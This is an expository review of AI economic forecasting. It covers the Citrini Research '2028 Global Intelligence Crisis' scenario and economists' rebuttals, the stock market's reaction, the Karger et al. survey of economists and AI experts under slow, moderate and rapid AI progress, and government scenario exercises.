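In February 2026 two investors started from a single premise and worked out its consequences much further. James van Geelen founded the analysis firm Citrini Research, and Fortune (2026) describes him as the top finance writer on the newsletter site Substack. Alap Shah is a Florida-based AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

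Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028, looking back on how the economy collapsed. Van Geelen and Shah call it a scenario, not a prediction. They wanted readers to prepare for "left tail" risks, meaning unlikely outcomes with very large losses.

The scenario assumes that AI keeps succeeding. By mid-2028, AI agents write essentially all code and carry out research projects that last many weeks. The best are smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, and an agent that costs $200 a month can do the work of a product manager who earns $180,000 a year. The scenario also assumes that firms and households adopt AI very quickly, so it doesn't start from capabilities alone.

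In the scenario, software companies suffer first. Coding agents become good enough in late 2025 that a company renting software can threaten to build its own version, and in one example the vendor offers a 30% discount to keep the customer. A reader who works at a big technology company, and who thinks Citrini overrates coding agents, pointed out that the threat works even if the agents aren't that good, as long as the salesperson believes it. Vendors also charge per user, so a client that lays off 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licenses. The vendors then lay off their own staff and spend some of the savings on AI.

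The effects then reach middlemen. AI agents shop for consumers and compare every price, so insurers, delivery apps and travel sites lose the money they made from customers who didn't bother to compare. Commissions for home buyers' agents fall from 2.5–3% of the price to under 1%, and shopping agents start to avoid credit cards because of their fees.

Layoffs then spread through office work. A product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Hundreds of thousands of people make similar moves, which pushes down pay for those who already had such jobs.

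Spending falls sharply because the job losses hit white-collar workers, who by Citrini's estimate make up half of US employment and account for about 75% of discretionary consumer spending. In its scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. The cut takes two or three quarters to appear because well-paid people can live on savings for a while. A recession begins in the second quarter of 2027.

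In an ordinary recession, weak sales lead firms to cut investment until conditions improve. In the memo, firms instead buy more AI to cut costs. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI, so its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. The extra spending pays for better AI, which allows more layoffs. Van Geelen and Shah see no natural brake on this cycle.

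The trouble reaches the financial system through private credit, loans made by investment funds instead of banks. These funds had lent heavily to software companies, expecting customers to keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 the customer-service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan. The funds should have been able to survive this, because their investors commit money for years and can't all withdraw it at once. But several of the firms that run the funds also own life insurers and have put policyholders' savings into the same loans. When regulators require insurers to hold more capital against the loans, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets just as buyers disappear, and markets crash in November 2027.

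In the scenario, by June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%, from a high of about 8,000 in October 2026 to roughly 5,000. A mortgage crisis is still only a threat. American homeowners owe about $13 trillion, and lenders assumed that borrowers with excellent credit would keep earning about the same for up to thirty years. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year, and more borrowers there are missing payments, though far fewer than in 2008. If mortgages fail, the analysts expect stocks to fall about 57%, as they did in the last financial crisis.

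The government responds late throughout the scenario. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on wages, and receipts are 12% below projections when people need more help. Congress is considering payments to displaced workers, partly funded by a tax on AI computing, but the parties are fighting over the plan before the presidential election.

### The economists' objections

Most of the criticism was that capability changes freely in the memo while institutions, prices and demand mostly stay where they were, or move only in ways that make things worse. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply by the strategist Frank Flight that the trading firm published two days after the memo, made this argument most fully. It begins with current data showing unemployment at 4.28%, job postings for software engineers up 11% on the year, and a stable share of people using AI daily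 at work. These figures are weak evidence against a crisis that starts a year later, and Van Geelen and Shah had written that the feedback loops hadn't yet begun.

The objection about adoption is stronger. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them. Citadel Securities argues that AI may improve itself without firms adopting it any faster, because they still have to reorganize work, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* quotes the University of Chicago economist Anil Kashyap, who similarly thinks the scenario has large organizations responding far faster than is plausible. He suggests that people who work in one ask themselves whether their firm could change that quickly.

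Citadel Securities also argues that automation would raise its own cost. Replacing office workers would take orders of magnitude more computing power than firms use now. That demand would raise the price of computing, and firms would stop replacing people in tasks where AI cost more than a person. The memo contains signs of a computing shortage. A leading maker of gas turbines has sold its entire output until 2040, and the main manufacturer of advanced chips is running at over 95% of capacity. Yet the price of AI keeps falling. Better algorithms and chips could lower the price despite the shortage, but the authors don't explain whether they would.

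The memo describes the losses to estate agents and insurers when commissions, insurance premiums and delivery fees fall, but has little on the customers who then have more to spend elsewhere. Citadel Securities expects lower costs to raise real incomes in this way. In the memo's scenario, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds also falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, which would normally lower mortgage rates and let many of the worried homeowners refinance, if their lenders still trusted their incomes. But falling prices can also hurt borrowers, because someone with a fixed mortgage and a shrinking salary owes more in real terms every year.

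The dispute about demand concerns "Ghost GDP", the memo's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Citadel Securities replies that GDP is by definition the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises while households buy less, another part of the sum must be rising.

Citadel Securities puts AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.5 trillion. In the memo, consumer spending is 70% of GDP, or about $23 trillion. If consumers cut spending by 5%, other buyers would have to spend about $1.1 trillion more to keep GDP level. If AI investment alone made up the difference, it would have to nearly triple. But in the memo, the large cloud companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers, roughly the 2026 level. On these rough numbers, output should fall.

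Output does fall in the memo, in 2027. Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom* lists the recession next to the memo's fast GDP growth, but these belong to different years, so they don't conflict. However, Van Geelen and Shah also write of 2028 that "the output is still there". If it is, somebody is buying it, so the economy isn't in a deep slump. The accounting rules out a lasting boom in output with no buyers, but it doesn't rule out a recession, which is enough for the crash.

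Citadel Securities accepts that owners of capital spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do. If $100 moves from workers, who would spend $90 of it, to shareholders, who would spend $40, demand falls by $50 unless the shareholders invest the rest or the government taxes and spends it. Citadel Securities thinks some combination of investment and redistribution would happen, and that demand could shrink permanently only if both failed.

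Critics also doubted that displaced workers would stay out of work. The market strategist Ed Yardeni, quoted by Finviz, expects AI to move labor into other work, as earlier inventions did. Citadel Securities cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that productivity growth would bring a 15-hour week. Productivity grew, but people mostly chose to buy more things. Van Geelen and Shah had anticipated this argument, writing that every new job in the past needed a human, whereas the AI in their scenario also gets better at the new jobs. This part of the dispute is more about capability than economics, since past technologies are a good guide only if there is still work that people do better than AI.

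The government's response is harder to settle. In a LessWrong discussion of the memo, also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one commenter asked why the Federal Reserve couldn't fix everything by creating money and giving it to households. Another replied that the tax authority already has payment details for a very large share of Americans and sent money out during the pandemic, so the obstacle is political will. Even if the government has a 95% chance of getting it right, the memo was about the other 5%. Neither Van Geelen and Shah nor Citadel Securities offers much evidence about how Congress behaves in a crisis. Whether the result is a bad year or a depression depends largely on that behavior, which a political scientist could assess better than any of them.

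Citadel Securities ends by arguing that a lasting collapse in demand would require adoption to accelerate, AI to replace nearly all labor, computing to grow without limits, investment to absorb almost none of the gains, and governments to do nothing. That is a lot to assume, although the conditions aren't independent, since AI good enough to replace nearly all labor would also spread faster. Unemployment of 10.2% would require much less, as the United States reached 10% in 2009 without any of these conditions. The list is a strong argument against Citrini's claim that the downturn has no natural end, but a weaker one against the downturn itself.

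Some critics gave Citrini partial credit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky pointed a *Financial Times* columnist to Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause". It is a precedent for workers missing out on the gains from a new technology. But the stagnation was long and the economy was growing, so the period offers little evidence about whether a crash would follow within two years.

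Bloch's companion memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, starts from the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. A premise about AI doesn't determine what happens to the economy, and the two memos differ in their other assumptions.

The Kent Clark Center asked a panel of finance economists to suppose that AI brings a productivity boom in services over five years, and to say whether this would substantially reduce the stock prices of firms with many white-collar employees. Weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed. Because the question takes the boom as given, the uncertainty must come from what firms, competitors and investors would do next.

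### The stock market's reaction

The memo came out on Sunday, February 22, and the S&P 500 fell about 1% the next day. Of the companies Van Geelen and Shah had named as losers, American Express fell 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% and Mastercard 5.8%, according to the LessWrong discussion. Commenters there noted that the *Wall Street Journal* attributed the fall directly to the memo. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) adds that IBM fell about 13% and that the investor Michael Burry, known for pessimistic bets, had shared the memo.

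The memo probably moved some of these prices, since the companies it named did so much worse than the market. But investors were already worried, and software stocks had fallen by a third from a peak the year before. The Kent Clark Center calls the memo "one catalyst" of the sell-off, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes the market dip as "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction.

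The falls also don't show that traders believed the story. If American Express would lose half its value in the memo's scenario, a 7% drop requires traders to raise their probability of that scenario by only 14 percentage points. Some may have sold just because they expected others to sell.

### Many authors or one story

Both exercises assume unusually capable AI. In Scenario 3 it can do all cognitive work, and in Citrini's 2028 it is smarter than almost everyone at almost everything. Yet unemployment reaches 40% in the boldest account from the workshop and 10.2% in the memo. Part of the gap may be because the workshop's figure is for 2030 and the memo stops in 2028. The memo also has many laid-off professionals driving for Uber, whom the official statistics count as employed, so the damage to them is mostly in their pay.

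They also differ about the history of labor's share of GDP. The workshop's skeptics thought it had stayed flat through earlier waves of technology. Van Geelen and Shah write that in the United States it fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and their scenario has it falling to 46% by 2028. Workshop attendees were asked about the whole world, so both accounts of the past could be right, but anyone who thinks the share has stayed flat will find a sudden drop less likely.

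Both exercises discuss India. The workshop's group on developing countries expected some disruption to India's outsourcing industry, but thought the country's large pool of technical talent could help it adopt AI selectively. The group's diagram allows for more than one outcome. The memo describes only one, in which clients cancel their contracts with Indian IT firms and the rupee loses 18% of its value in four months, because income from IT services had been paying for India's trade deficit.

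The workshop's advantage was that thirty people with different backgrounds wrote separately about three levels of AI, so a conclusion that appeared across their accounts didn't depend on one person's assumptions. But the workshop produced a list of themes, which is difficult to argue with. Nobody published a step-by-step rebuttal of the 40% figure, because the steps behind it weren't set out in a single chain.

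The memo had such a chain, with dates and amounts, and within days economists could identify the links they doubted. Its strongest passages are about private credit and life insurers, which investment analysts understand well. Economists mostly attacked the links about how governments, prices and total demand would respond, where analysts who pick stocks have less of an advantage. Because the memo considers only one premise, it can't show whether a somewhat weaker AI would cause a somewhat smaller crisis or none.

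Neither exercise assigned probabilities to its premises or had one group of people estimate the same economic figure at several levels of AI capability. Karger and colleagues did collect such estimates in their 2026 survey.

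## A survey of economists under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and about half the team works at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get useful predictions from experts and the public. The results cover 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

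The survey took participants eight hours on average. For each question about the US economy in 2030 and 2050, they gave an unconditional forecast and a forecast for each of three levels of AI progress (slow, moderate and rapid). They also estimated how likely each level was. On the main questions, they gave 10th and 90th percentile forecasts for the unconditional and rapid cases.

### Who took part

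To qualify, an economist needed a PhD, a job with an organization in an OECD country, and either 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 economics institutions. The team found candidates through publications on AI, growth and technological change, speaker lists from events on the economics of AI, and the staff lists of leading departments. They also invited every Nobel laureate in economics and several hundred other prominent economists, but the final sample includes only two of them. Of the others in the sample, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on AI.

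The team picked the 27 AI industry participants at random from engineers and researchers at companies with the largest or highest-rated models and at the best-funded AI startups. The 25 policy specialists work at US think tanks and similar organizations. The team reached superforecasters through contacts from earlier projects and recruited the public on CloudResearch Connect, a website for paid survey-takers.

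The team contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey, although it paid $100 an hour. After checking their credentials, the team kept 121. People willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may well think differently about AI from those who are not. The economists who answered were also less senior and more often based in Europe than those the team had approached. Of those who answered, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of the whole list, and 60% were based in Europe, compared with 41%.

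Karger and colleagues gave some economists up to 13 times as much weight as others to correct for experience and continent. The weights change the headline results. Under rapid progress, the economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 55% with the weights and 58% without them. Their forecast for growth in the late 2040s is 3.5% with the weights and 4% without.

### The three premises

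Each premise describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, with examples from research, problem-solving, creative work, independent action and robotics.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated labs quickly improve solar cells | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take up to five days | All of them, at least as well as any human |
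| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints | Can replace nearly all customer service staff and run projects lasting several days | Outdoes all paralegals and clerks; runs a publishing company as well as a highly competent CEO |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Pulitzer-caliber novels |
| Robots | Unload the dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do the dishes in any US home as fast as most people | Do the dishes anywhere in the world and fix the plumbing while they are at it |

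Participants imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing which of the three descriptions best fit the world, and estimated the chance that each would be the panel's most common choice. The panel gives the question a definite answer even though real AI will not match any description exactly. But the probabilities therefore reflect some uncertainty about the panel as well as about AI.

Participants also saw the results of an earlier survey, in which experts expected about 30% of such a panel to choose slow progress, 48% moderate and 22% rapid. The economists' own averages were 39%, 47% and 14%.

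The scenarios describe what AI can do, so participants had to forecast how widely people would use it. One question asked what share of work hours would involve generative AI, which was about 3% in late 2024. The median economist expected 10% at the beginning of 2030, and only 24% under rapid progress, even though AI in that scenario can outdo every clerical worker.

To match people on cost and reliability, an AI must cost no more to run than a suitable professional earned in 2025 for the same amount of time, and it must usually be at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living. Without this rule, a system that drafts contracts for $5,000 each, or gets one in three wrong, could count as able to draft contracts, and an economist could reasonably object that no law firm would use it. The rule removes high cost and poor quality as reasons for slow adoption. It also makes the premises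 more demanding than a comparison with METR's time horizons suggests, because those count tasks that a system completes only half the time.

The cost rule sets only a maximum. An employer has little reason to replace a clerk with an AI that costs the same, but a very strong reason if the AI costs a hundredth as much. Both costs satisfy the premise, so participants had to guess which to assume.

The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the nearer forecasts cover growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and participation at the start of 2030. An economist who expected most of the progress to come during 2030 could therefore accept the rapid scenario and still forecast ordinary growth.

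The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite problem, because the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI between 2030 and 2050. One economist assumed that AI would reach the rapid level by 2050 in all three scenarios. Another expected it to plateau at some point, sooner or later depending on the scenario. If many others reasoned in these ways, the differences between the scenarios in 2050 partly reflect how early AI advances, and understate the difference between having very capable AI and not having it.

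### What economists expect

The table gives the economists' median forecasts for 2050, except for the first row, which gives their average probabilities. The growth figures are yearly averages for 2045–2049, and household income is in 2023 dollars.

| | Recent figure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
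| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 | $93,175 |

Individual probabilities varied widely around the averages. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of about 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

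The economists' unconditional forecast is for growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–2029, which is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

By the team's calculation, the extra percentage point of annual growth under rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the unconditional forecast. Under rapid progress, the economy more than doubles between 2025 and 2050, but median household income rises by only 24% from its 2023 level. Population growth accounts for some of the gap. The rest is consistent with the economists' forecasts that owners of capital will receive more of the country's output and hold more of its wealth.

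Karger and colleagues stress that these changes are large but have precedents. They note that the richest tenth last held 80% of US wealth in 1939, and that labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s. But participation was low then because far fewer women had paid jobs, so the second precedent is a poor guide to how a country would cope if millions of people left work because AI could do it more cheaply.

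The estimate that AI would eliminate about 10 million jobs by 2050 comes from comparing two scenarios. Labor force participation falls from 62% to 55% under rapid progress and to 59.2% under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people in an adult population of 270 million, and the team rounds this down to 10 million. This assumes that AI has almost no effect on participation in the slow scenario.

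The Congressional Budget Office, which accounts for an aging population, expects participation of about 62% in 2050. So either the economists expect aging to reduce participation much more than the CBO does, or they expect AI to push some people out of work even when it progresses slowly. If the CBO is right about everything other than AI, AI would cause nearly all of the fall to 55%, and the loss would be closer to 19 million people.

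The survey's main labor market measure was participation, but it also asked about unemployment, which can be compared directly with Amodei's warning of 10–20% within five years. Under rapid progress, the median economist expects unemployment of 6% at the beginning of 2030, with typical low and high figures of 3.5% and 9.9%. A typical economist therefore sees about a one in ten chance that, under rapid progress, unemployment will reach even the bottom of Amodei's range by then. The AI experts' median is 7%, with a typical high figure of 10.8%.

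The economists' forecasts for types of work are harder to reconcile with the rapid scenario's premise that AI is better than any paralegal, bookkeeper or freelance programmer. About 20% of the labor force now works in the survey's "business and analytical" category, which covers information, finance and business services. Under rapid progress, economists still expect 20–21% in 2050, while superforecasters expect 16%. Economists expect goods-producing work, such as manufacturing and construction, to shrink most, from 13% to 8%, and care and service work to grow from 46% to 57%. The categories group workers by industry, so an accountant at a hospital counts as a care worker, which may hide some of the change in office jobs.

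### How the other groups differed

All four groups gave similar odds of rapid progress, and their unconditional growth forecasts for the late 2020s are between 2.4% and 2.5%. Their forecasts differ more for the late 2040s under rapid progress. The brackets in the table below give the median low figure and the median high figure among participants.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 |
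|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) | 80% (70–85) |
| AI experts | 16% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) | 54.0% (45.7–61.3) | 80% (70–90) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) | 54.6% (46.8–63.0) | 75% (65–85) |
| General public | 18% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) | 58.0% (53.3–62.5) | 80% (73–85) |

AI experts expect the fastest growth, and a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10% a year or more, but they don't expect the typical household to benefit from it. Under rapid progress, they forecast a median household income of $95,000, compared with the economists' $100,000, and expect labor's share of output to fall to 40%. No group's median growth forecast is close to the 30% a year that some researchers think advanced AI could bring.

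The medians are uncertain because there were so few respondents. The team estimated how much they would vary if a different sample of similar people had been surveyed. The plausible range is 3% to 4% for the economists' growth forecast of 3.5%, and 3.5% to 7% for the AI experts' 5.3%. The AI experts probably expect faster growth, but the size of the gap is unclear. For the economists' 55% participation forecast, the range is 50% to 59%.

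In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to a different sample, the 54 economists on its monthly panel. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey. Their forecasts under that premise were close to the earlier ones, with growth of 4% instead of 3.5% in the late 2040s and the same figures for participation and wealth. The panel economists may have thought rapid progress more likely because most of them answered later, or because the panel recruits different people. Either way, the forecasts under each premise remained usable when the odds of the premise changed, which is one of the main arguments for asking conditional questions.

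The panel also included 51 computer scientists, a group the main survey lacked. Under rapid progress, they expected growth of 5.5% in the late 2040s and participation of 50%.

### The reasons they gave

Participants explained their forecasts in writing. The team used a language model to find and count the most common arguments, and checked the results by hand.

When economists explained why very capable AI would bring only modest growth, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One economist wrote that the typical manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, but not to transform the economy within five years.

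Others pointed to physical limits, since power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Many listed forces that would slow growth regardless of AI, including an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change. One participant expected AI to add about two percentage points to growth by 2030 and these forces to cancel part of the gain.

A few of the arguments concern measurement. One economist noted that many uses of ChatGPT are free and so don't show up in GDP, and that cheaper medical diagnoses could reduce the health sector's recorded output. Measurement also affects total factor productivity, which rises less than output per hour because AI needs enormous spending on data centers and national accounts attribute much of the resulting output to that extra capital. Economists expected total factor productivity to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s under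 rapid progress, compared with 1.5% in their unconditional forecast.

Economists saw faster scientific research as the most promising route to higher growth. Participants with the highest growth forecasts also relied on faster research, and a few doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world. Under rapid progress, several economists also worried about social unrest, mass exit from the workforce or losing control of AI.

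The two most common arguments about labor force participation were that AI will replace workers and that new occupations will appear. Some economists also thought that longer lives or more flexible jobs would keep older people working, while others expected participation to fall because AI would make people rich enough to stop working. A forecast of 55% can therefore describe either a jobs crisis or many people retiring early because they can afford to. The forecasts of life satisfaction don't suggest either outcome. Economists expect the average American to rate life at 6.5 out of 10 in 2050 under rapid progress and 6.7 under slow progress, about the same as today.

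Superforecasters relied on past growth rates more than any other group did, and AI policy specialists worried more about a collapse in AI investment.

### Checking that the forecasts add up

If AI progress is likely, why do the economists expect growth of only 2.5%? Part of the answer is arithmetic. Weighting their growth forecast for each scenario by its probability gives:

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.8% + 0.14 × 3.5% ≈ 2.6%

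This is very close to their unconditional forecast. Rapid progress adds 1.5 points to growth compared with slow progress, but because it has only a 14% chance, it contributes just 0.2 points to the total. Moderate progress adds less but is much more likely, so it contributes almost 0.4 points.

The two figures need not match exactly, even if every economist is consistent. The rule that an unconditional forecast equals the weighted sum applies to each person's averages, but the survey collected medians. Combining economists' forecasts can add a further discrepancy, because the economist with the median forecast under rapid progress may not be the one with the median forecast overall.

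In an invented example, three economists all expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects it to bring 3% growth, for an overall average of 2.1%. The second gives it 40% and expects 8%, for an average of 4.4%. The third gives it 10% and expects 4%, for an average of 2.2%. Their mean probability for rapid progress is 20% and their median growth forecast for it is 4%, so the weighted sum is 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4%. Their median unconditional forecast is 2.2%, which differs from the weighted sum even though each economist's forecasts are consistent.

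The same sum for the wealth share of the richest tenth gives 75%, exactly the economists' unconditional forecast. For participation it gives 57.6%, against an unconditional forecast of 58.3%. The AI experts' growth forecasts fit worst, with a weighted sum of 3.7% for the late 2040s and an unconditional median of 3%. Their forecasts are much more spread out, so the effect in the invented example is probably stronger for them. Some of them may also have given inconsistent answers.

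Karger and colleagues ran seven checks of their own on each person's answers. Some flagged contradictions, such as shares of the workforce that added up to more than 100%, or an unconditional forecast far from the weighted sum. Others flagged unusual answers, such as growth above 30% a year, or a belief that AI would push a figure in the opposite direction from the one more than 85% of participants expected. The team emailed experts and superforecasters about their flagged answers and let them decide whether to change them, but did not contact members of the public.

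The team then discarded answers only when a person's unconditional forecast fell outside the range of their three conditional forecasts. For example, someone who expects between 2% and 3.5% growth in every scenario can't consistently expect 4% overall. For growth in the late 2040s, this rule removed 5 of the 69 economists and 115 of the 401 members of the public.

The corrections and removals changed the forecasts little. The economists' growth forecast for 2025–2029 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the AI experts' fell from 4% to 3.7%. The economists' participation forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 55.5% to 55%. Emailing people about unusual answers could have nudged them towards the majority, and most of the changes to the growth forecasts went in that direction, but the changes were too small to alter the main findings.

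The survey also asked economists to forecast growth to 2030 under rapid progress if Congress passed none of six policies. Their median forecast was 3%, compared with 3.3% when the question didn't mention policy. The economists thought most of these policies unlikely and their effects small, so the two figures should be almost equal. The 0.3-point gap is therefore a reasonable guess at the noise in such answers. For comparison, the whole difference in forecast growth between slow and rapid progress over the same period is 1.3 points.

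### What the premises leave out

Each scenario covers both desk work and robotics, which may progress at very different rates. AI might outperform every paralegal years before robots can do plumbing. Participants who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Progress in robotics affects which jobs displaced office workers can move into, so two economists who both accepted the rapid scenario could be picturing quite different labor markets. The team accepts that this may explain some of the apparent disagreement about economic effects, but thinks the amount is small.

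The survey also has no separate scenario for superintelligence. In its rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human workers and runs companies as well as very good human executives do. In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that level during 2027 and goes far beyond it within months. The survey offered only three scenarios, so anyone who expected such a future had to count it as rapid progress, along with much milder outcomes. The 3.5% growth forecast therefore doesn't estimate the economic effect of superintelligence, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of explosive growth in the 2030s doesn't directly contradict it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture the most extreme views in the industry.

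The survey covers only the United States, although most of the economists who answered were based in Europe. It omits the countries that sell office services to American firms, which were a concern both at the Boston workshop and for Citrini.

### Six policies

The survey's political content mostly concerns six proposals. Participants estimated the effect of each on growth and participation, assuming that it became law by the end of 2026 and the others did not. The table shows the economists' median estimate of each proposal's effect on participation in 2030 under rapid progress, in percentage points, and the share of economists who support it.

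| Proposal | Effect on participation | Economists in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | +1 | 72% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 62% |
| A "Manhattan Project" spending 0.4% of GDP a year on AI | 0 | 56% |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | −2 | 37% |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0 | 31% |
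| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | +2 | 14% |

Economists favor retraining and expect it to add about 2.8 million people to the labor force if AI progress is rapid. They expect the job guarantee to add twice as many, but few support it, and many called the jobs make-work that would draw people away from more productive employers. Among the public, 57% support the guarantee. The two groups have similar economic forecasts, so their disagreement must come mainly from values or from views about how well governments run such programs.

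Participants also estimated the chance that the US would adopt each policy by the end of 2026. These are the survey's only forecasts of government action. The economists' median estimates ranged from under 1% for the basic income and the job guarantee to 15% for the Manhattan Project. Some participants wrote that rapid AI progress would make a basic income inevitable in the long run.

The survey did not ask how likely any policy was under rapid progress or at any date after 2026. It also had no questions about elections, AI regulation or relations with China. Economists forecasting participation in 2050 had to make their own assumptions about all of these, without input from political scientists, who could have supplied better ones.

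## Combining both kinds of expertise: government and think-tank exercises

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had to guess at 25 years of politics, and the *AI 2027* team had to guess at both politics and the labor market. An exercise can reduce this guesswork by having AI specialists write the assumptions about AI capabilities and economists, political scientists and generalists forecast the effects. Each group then reviews the other's part.

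The main argument for combining the two kinds of expertise is that each group is weak where the other is strong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that computer scientists are ill-equipped to predict how AI will spread through the economy, while generalists have trouble with the technology. They cite an experiment that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people forecast AI test scores. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and they kept doing so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved.

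AI researchers usually predict when a capability will first exist, perhaps only inside the company that built it, while economists predict when it will change the economy. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The mutual review is meant to catch misunderstandings. If a premise states that AI can do a paralegal's job, the AI specialist who wrote it may have in mind a system that reads a client's files, prepares the documents and asks a lawyer when it is unsure. An economist who last tried a chatbot two years ago may picture something that drafts letters, and so forecast few job losses. An AI specialist reading the economist's reasoning would notice the difference. The economist would ask what the system costs to run, which affects how many law firms would buy it.

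Dividing the work also leaves nobody responsible for forecasting how politics will affect AI progress, because the AI specialists aren't forecasting what Congress will do and the political scientists have agreed to take the AI capabilities as given. The exercise therefore needs someone to ask explicitly whether the government might restrict AI before it reaches those capabilities.

### Four exercises and who took part

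The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in 2026. The report updates scenarios that the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. For the new version, the office worked with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and with experts from government, universities and industry.

Staff at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote the scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, and a group of 20 experts criticized the drafts. The centre excluded people who worked directly for industry. The group included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so two of the people behind *AI 2027* also reviewed one of its main alternatives.

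*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They received the scenarios in advance and spent the day discussing the consequences, which makes this the clearest case of one group writing premises for another.

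In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, held the fourth exercise, a two-day workshop for about 20 people. Each team combined technical experts, AI policy experts and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters.

Labor economists are hard to find in these exercises. The Centre for Future Generations lists its reviewers' specialties as AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, US national security and biotechnology risks. The Ottawa workshop drew mainly on security and AI expertise. Threshold 2030 had many more economists, but nobody there turned their work into connected scenarios.

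### Choosing the premises

Most of the organizers listed the main uncertainties about AI, combined their possible outcomes in every way, and then discarded most of the combinations. In 2023 the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Checking each pair of outcomes for consistency eliminated the incoherent combinations and left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

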